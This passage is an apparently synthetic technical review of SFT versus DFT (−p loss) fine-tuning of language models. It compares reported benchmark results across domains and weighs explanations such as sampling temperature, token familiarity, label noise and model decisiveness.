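Two other groups found similar gaps. Li and colleagues trained on 67,000 NuminaMath examples and used the same sampling procedure. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, cross-entropy averaged 17.00% and the −p loss, which has the same gradient as token-level DFT, averaged 32.75%. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* trained small added matrices instead of the full model and also averaged 16 answers per question. SFT scored 15.47% and DFT scored 32.81% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Their respective scores were 21.93% and 37.52% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 20.00% and 34.66% on the newer Qwen3-4B-Base.

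The gap is much smaller in *GFT*, which also trained these baselines on 100,000 NuminaMath examples. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, SFT scored 46.8% and DFT 49.7% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, SFT averaged 40.0% and DFT 40.8%.

The papers' results differ almost entirely in the SFT scores. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Wu and colleagues report 64.89% for DFT and 43.76% for SFT on Math500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark, while *GFT* reports 64.35% for DFT and 60.66% for SFT on MATH. On AMC 2023, Wu and colleagues report 38.13% for DFT and 18.75% for SFT, while *GFT* reports 36.40% and 31.25%.

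Different sampling settings could produce this pattern. A DFT model is nearly deterministic, so it gives much the same answers at any temperature. An SFT model gives more probability to alternative tokens, and at temperature 1.0 it will sometimes sample an unlikely one that ruins a long solution. A lower temperature would therefore help SFT far more than DFT. It would also help the base model, which scored 46.54% on MATH in *GFT* and 31.66% on Math500 in Wu and colleagues' tests. Other differences in training or prompts may have contributed.

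Sabbaghi and colleagues give more direct evidence that the result depends on sampling. They repeated the NuminaMath experiment with three models and tested them with both greedy decoding and pass@8 at temperature 0.7. Their MATH500 results, in per cent, include their method InfoSFT, which gives most weight to tokens of moderate probability.

| Model | Greedy: SFT | Greedy: DFT | Greedy: InfoSFT | pass@8: SFT | pass@8: DFT | pass@8: InfoSFT |
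|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61.6 | 59.2 | 66.2 | 81.1 | 77.0 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.0 | 15.5 | 27.8 | 57.4 | 29.6 | 58.8 |

With greedy decoding, SFT beat DFT on two of the three models. SFT also had a higher pass@8 on all three, as we would expect if DFT removes less common but correct solutions. On 83 problems from the AMC 12 competition, SFT beat DFT on all three models with greedy decoding, though by only about one problem on the smallest model.

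The Llama result contradicts Wu and colleagues, who found that DFT scored 27.44% on Math500 with the same model, compared with 16.85% for SFT. Sabbaghi and colleagues used half the learning rate, which may have lowered DFT's score more than SFT's.

### Where removing the weight hurts

Wu and colleagues found that DFT did worse than SFT on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, though it had done better in mathematics. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They explain that DFT weights tokens by the model's confidence and so reinforces what the model already predicts. This explanation is sensible, but it concerns which tokens carry new information. The inverse-probability reward is the same in both domains, so an explanation based on it doesn't predict that removing it would help in mathematics but hurt on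 factual questions.

Li and colleagues studied this dependence with 8 models and 27 benchmarks in 7 domains. They sorted tasks by the mean probability that the base model assigned to the tokens of the training text. Across the models, this mean was about 0.8 on mathematics, between 0.50 and 0.59 on medical reasoning, and at most 0.07 on puzzles in which keyboard characters form the shapes of large letters. The table gives their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with scores in per cent and the −p loss listed as DFT.

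| Training data | Mean token probability | Base | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| Medical reasoning | 0.53 | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Seven low-resource languages | not reported | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Letter puzzles | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.00 |

The reversal on the puzzles is clearer with Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 35.20% of them after SFT and none after training with −p. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, the model scored 44.92 before training, 82.48 after SFT and 10.15 after training with −p.

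Li and colleagues call their scale a continuum of model capability, but it uses mean token probability, which reflects how familiar the text of the demonstrations is to the model rather than its ability. Before training, LLaMA-3.1-8B solved about 1% of the mathematics problems and 22% of the medical questions, yet mathematics is at the strong end of the scale and medicine is in the middle. Familiarity also determines how much of the training signal DFT keeps, because DFT's weights are the same token probabilities.

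On the puzzles, DFT seems to fail because it learns too slowly. Minimising the −p loss means maximising the mean probability of the training tokens, yet Li and colleagues found that on the puzzles this mean was higher after training with cross-entropy than after training with −p. Zhang and Sabuncu found a similar problem in image classifiers trained from scratch with the same loss.

Comparing domains also changes the dataset and the test, so Li and colleagues varied model size within one domain. They trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions and had an automatic judge compare the answers of each DFT-style (−p) model with those of its SFT counterpart. The −p model won 42.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.0% at 7 billion and 57.1% at 14 billion. In mathematics, the advantage of −p also grew as model size increased from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

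The paper says that only the size of the base model changes in the instruction experiment, but its appendix lists different learning rates and batch sizes for the three models. The largest model's learning rate was one fiftieth of the smallest model's. The trend fits the inverse-probability explanation, but it could partly reflect these different settings.

Results on code are less orderly. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the programming dataset Magicoder and found −p ahead, by 77.8% to 74.7% on average. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* used the same dataset with three other models. DFT beat SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the weakest of the three at programming, by 32.81% to 30.19%. It lost slightly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and clearly on Qwen3-4B-Base, where it scored 40.04%, compared with 45.72% for SFT and 39.70% for the base model. If base accuracy were a good guide to where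 DFT helps, we would expect the opposite order.

Reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 also gave conflicting results. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with this kind of data, DFT beat SFT by 9 points. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 traces and found that DFT made the model worse. Accuracy on AMC problems was 43.7% before training, 52.4% after two passes of SFT and 38.1% after DFT. On AIME 2024, the figures were 16.3%, 20.0% and 8.8%.

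Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute this to the format of the traces, which begin and end with special markers that the model had rarely seen. DFT gives unlikely tokens almost no weight, so the model doesn't learn the format. But the format can't be the only reason. After one pass of SFT had made the markers likely, continuing with DFT lowered accuracy on AMC from 49.2% to 33.6%, while continuing with InfoSFT raised it to 50.9%.

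Different limits on response length may explain part of the disagreement with Wu and colleagues. Sabbaghi and colleagues allowed responses of up to about 16,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues report a limit of 4,096 tokens for their tests, but their training data included traces of up to 8,192 tokens. If SFT taught their model to write traces of that length, the limit would have cut some of them off before the final answer.

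Wu and colleagues don't claim that DFT is better than SFT in general, and they had not tested it on larger models or a broad range of tasks. They also warn that DFT may not suit hard examples or domains that are rare in the training data, because the model initially gives such examples a low probability.

### Gains with no inverse probability to remove

One of Wu and colleagues' experiments is a strong test of their explanation, although they designed it to see how DFT performs when each question has more than one accepted answer. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones, and trained the same model on them.

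Corrêa and colleagues proved that SFT on this data is ordinary REINFORCE at the start of training, so the inverse probability cancels in the average. As training continues, the model moves away from the one that generated the data, and the cancellation becomes approximate.

Training on the model's own correct answers gave an average of 23.97% with SFT and 35.43% with DFT. This gap of 11.5 points is nearly as large as the 13.6-point gap on NuminaMath. DFT also beat GRPO, which averaged 32.00%. If DFT works by removing the inverse probability, it should add little in this experiment, because SFT's reward is already constant. DFT's multiplier replaces that constant reward with one that is higher for tokens the model already prefers.

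Li and colleagues tested the loss log(1 − p), which bears on the claim that an unbounded reward is harmful. In policy-gradient form, this loss has a reward of 1/(1 − p) for the demonstrated token. The reward is 2 at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.99, and it grows without limit as the token becomes more likely, whereas SFT's reward grows without limit as the token becomes less likely. Trained on all tokens of the mathematics data, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did better with this loss than with cross-entropy. An unbounded reward can therefore work well, and its effect seems to depend on which tokens it favours.

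They also ran ordinary cross-entropy on mathematics but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2. The average accuracies were close to those of −p: 10.33% against 10.56% on LLaMA-3.1-8B, 32.04% against 32.75% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and 38.16% against 36.51% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The remaining tokens kept their inverse-probability reward, which ranges from 1 to 5. This result is equally compatible with a weaker version of Wu and colleagues' explanation, in which only very large weights do harm, and with the view that very unlikely tokens are bad training material whatever their weight.

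InfoSFT's results are evidence against the idea that a constant reward is best. In its policy-gradient form, the reward rises as the token becomes less likely, from about 2.6 at p = 0.5 to 7.2 at p = 0.01 and 11.8 at p = 0.0001. It rises much more slowly than SFT's reward but, like SFT's, has no upper limit. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' tests, InfoSFT beat DFT on MATH500 with all three models, under both greedy decoding and pass@8. They designed InfoSFT, so an independent test would be useful.

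### Noisy or interchangeable tokens

A different explanation is that many unlikely tokens in the demonstrations aren't worth learning because they are mistakes or arbitrary choices of wording. Li and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes with OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B already answered more than 80% of them correctly. With clean training labels, cross-entropy scored 95.0% on the larger model and 91.0% on the smaller, while −p scored 93.4% and 86.2%. After they corrupted some of the labels, cross-entropy fell to about 27% on both models, while −p still scored 91.6% and 85.0%.

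The model and the questions were the same in both conditions, so the labels caused the reversal here. Li and colleagues nevertheless place the clean run at the weak end of their scale and the noisy run at the strong end, which stretches a scale meant to measure the base model. The size of the collapse is also puzzling. Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, yet they describe the noise as small, and maximum likelihood should in principle withstand small, evenly spread noise.

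Li and colleagues' theory also depends on demonstrations that disagree with the correct answer. They prove a result about how fast cross-entropy and −p reduce the chance of a wrong next token at the first instant of training. If the model gives every token the same probability, cross-entropy reduces it faster. If the model usually gives the correct token and the demonstrated token a combined probability of at least 0.55, −p reduces it faster. The proof assumes that each context has one correct token and one demonstrated token, and it simplifies how the network's parameters affect the logits.

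We can see where the advantage of −p comes from by looking at a single context. If the demonstrated token is correct, both losses raise its probability, and cross-entropy raises it faster because its gradient is 1/p times as large. So −p can only do better when the demonstrated token is wrong. Suppose the model gives the correct token 0.6, the demonstrated token 0.3 and a third token 0.1. A small step of size ε on the logits lowers the correct token's probability by 0.264ε with cross-entropy and by 0.079ε with −p. Both losses make the model worse, and −p does less damage. (In a real network, interference between contexts could also favour one loss or the other.)

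Mistakes alone probably can't explain the mathematics results, because DFT kept its lead when the training data had verified answers, including ones the model had generated. But a correct solution can still contain many interchangeable words, and evidence from another weighting method suggests that these matter.

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* included EAFT in its comparison. EAFT reduces a token's weight when the model is confident about what comes next, so that training won't overwrite firm predictions. Where the model is uncertain, the token keeps most of its weight. If conflicts with confident predictions were the main problem with SFT, EAFT should have helped, but it averaged 14.40%, 22.73% and 19.75% on the three models, about the same as SFT's 15.47%, 21.93% and 20.00%. DFT, which gained more than 14 points on each model, also reduces the weight of unlikely tokens where the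 model is uncertain, including where several wordings would work.

### Pretrained knowledge and step size

DFT might protect what the model learned in pretraining, because it gives unlikely tokens less weight. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* tested this by evaluating models trained on mathematics with three general benchmarks. SFT and DFT averaged 31.15% and 31.83% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and 41.02% and 41.04% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On Qwen3-4B-Base, DFT did worse, with 45.58% against 48.16% for SFT. DFT gained about 15 points in mathematics on each model, but it did not preserve general abilities noticeably better than SFT.

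A method that only protected existing performance could at best match the base model, and DFT far exceeded it in mathematics. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score was 22.01% before training, 20.00% after SFT and 34.66% after DFT. Protection might still matter within mathematics, since SFT sometimes made the model worse than the base.

DFT shrinks the gradient, but its advantage must come from shrinking some tokens' updates more than others, because simply lowering the learning rate does not seem to help SFT. In the learning-rate sweep, SFT got worse at the lowest rate. Li and colleagues also tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 with one model in each setting, and saw no notable change over most of that range. Weighting whole responses by their geometric-mean probability, which acts much like a slightly lower learning rate, did not improve on SFT either.

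### Making the model more decisive

Most of the mathematics results fit the explanation that DFT concentrates the model's probability on solutions it can already produce. DFT's optimum puts all the probability on the most common continuation, and a model sampled at temperature 1.0 makes fewer random errors if it rarely departs from its most likely continuation. This would explain why DFT gains so much when it trains on the model's own answers, which contain nothing that the base model couldn't already write.

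The speed of the improvement supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues report that DFT passed SFT's best final accuracy within the first 10 to 20 training steps. At 256 examples per step, the model had seen at most about 5,000 of the 100,000 solutions by then. The learning rate was still below its full value, because warm-up lasted for the first 10% of training, or about 39 steps. It seems unlikely that the model learned much new mathematics in that time.

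Li and colleagues got a similar result by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on the 10% of tokens that it had predicted best before training. These tokens must have had probabilities close to 1, so the model could learn almost no new mathematics from them. Yet training on them gave the highest accuracy for each of the three losses tried, −log p, −p and log(1 − p), well above SFT on every token. The inverse-probability reward is also close to 1 at such high probabilities, so cross-entropy did well with that weight still in place.

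This explanation also predicts DFT's failures. A model can't become more decisive about facts, languages or formats it hasn't learned, and DFT did badly on Natural Questions, low-resource languages and letter puzzles. The explanation also predicts that DFT's lead will shrink when sampling is less random, as it did with greedy decoding on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The main result it doesn't explain is the 12-point lead that remained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Testing the same trained models at a range of temperatures, and comparing SFT and DFT each at its best, would show how much of the published gap comes from sampling and how much from better solutions.
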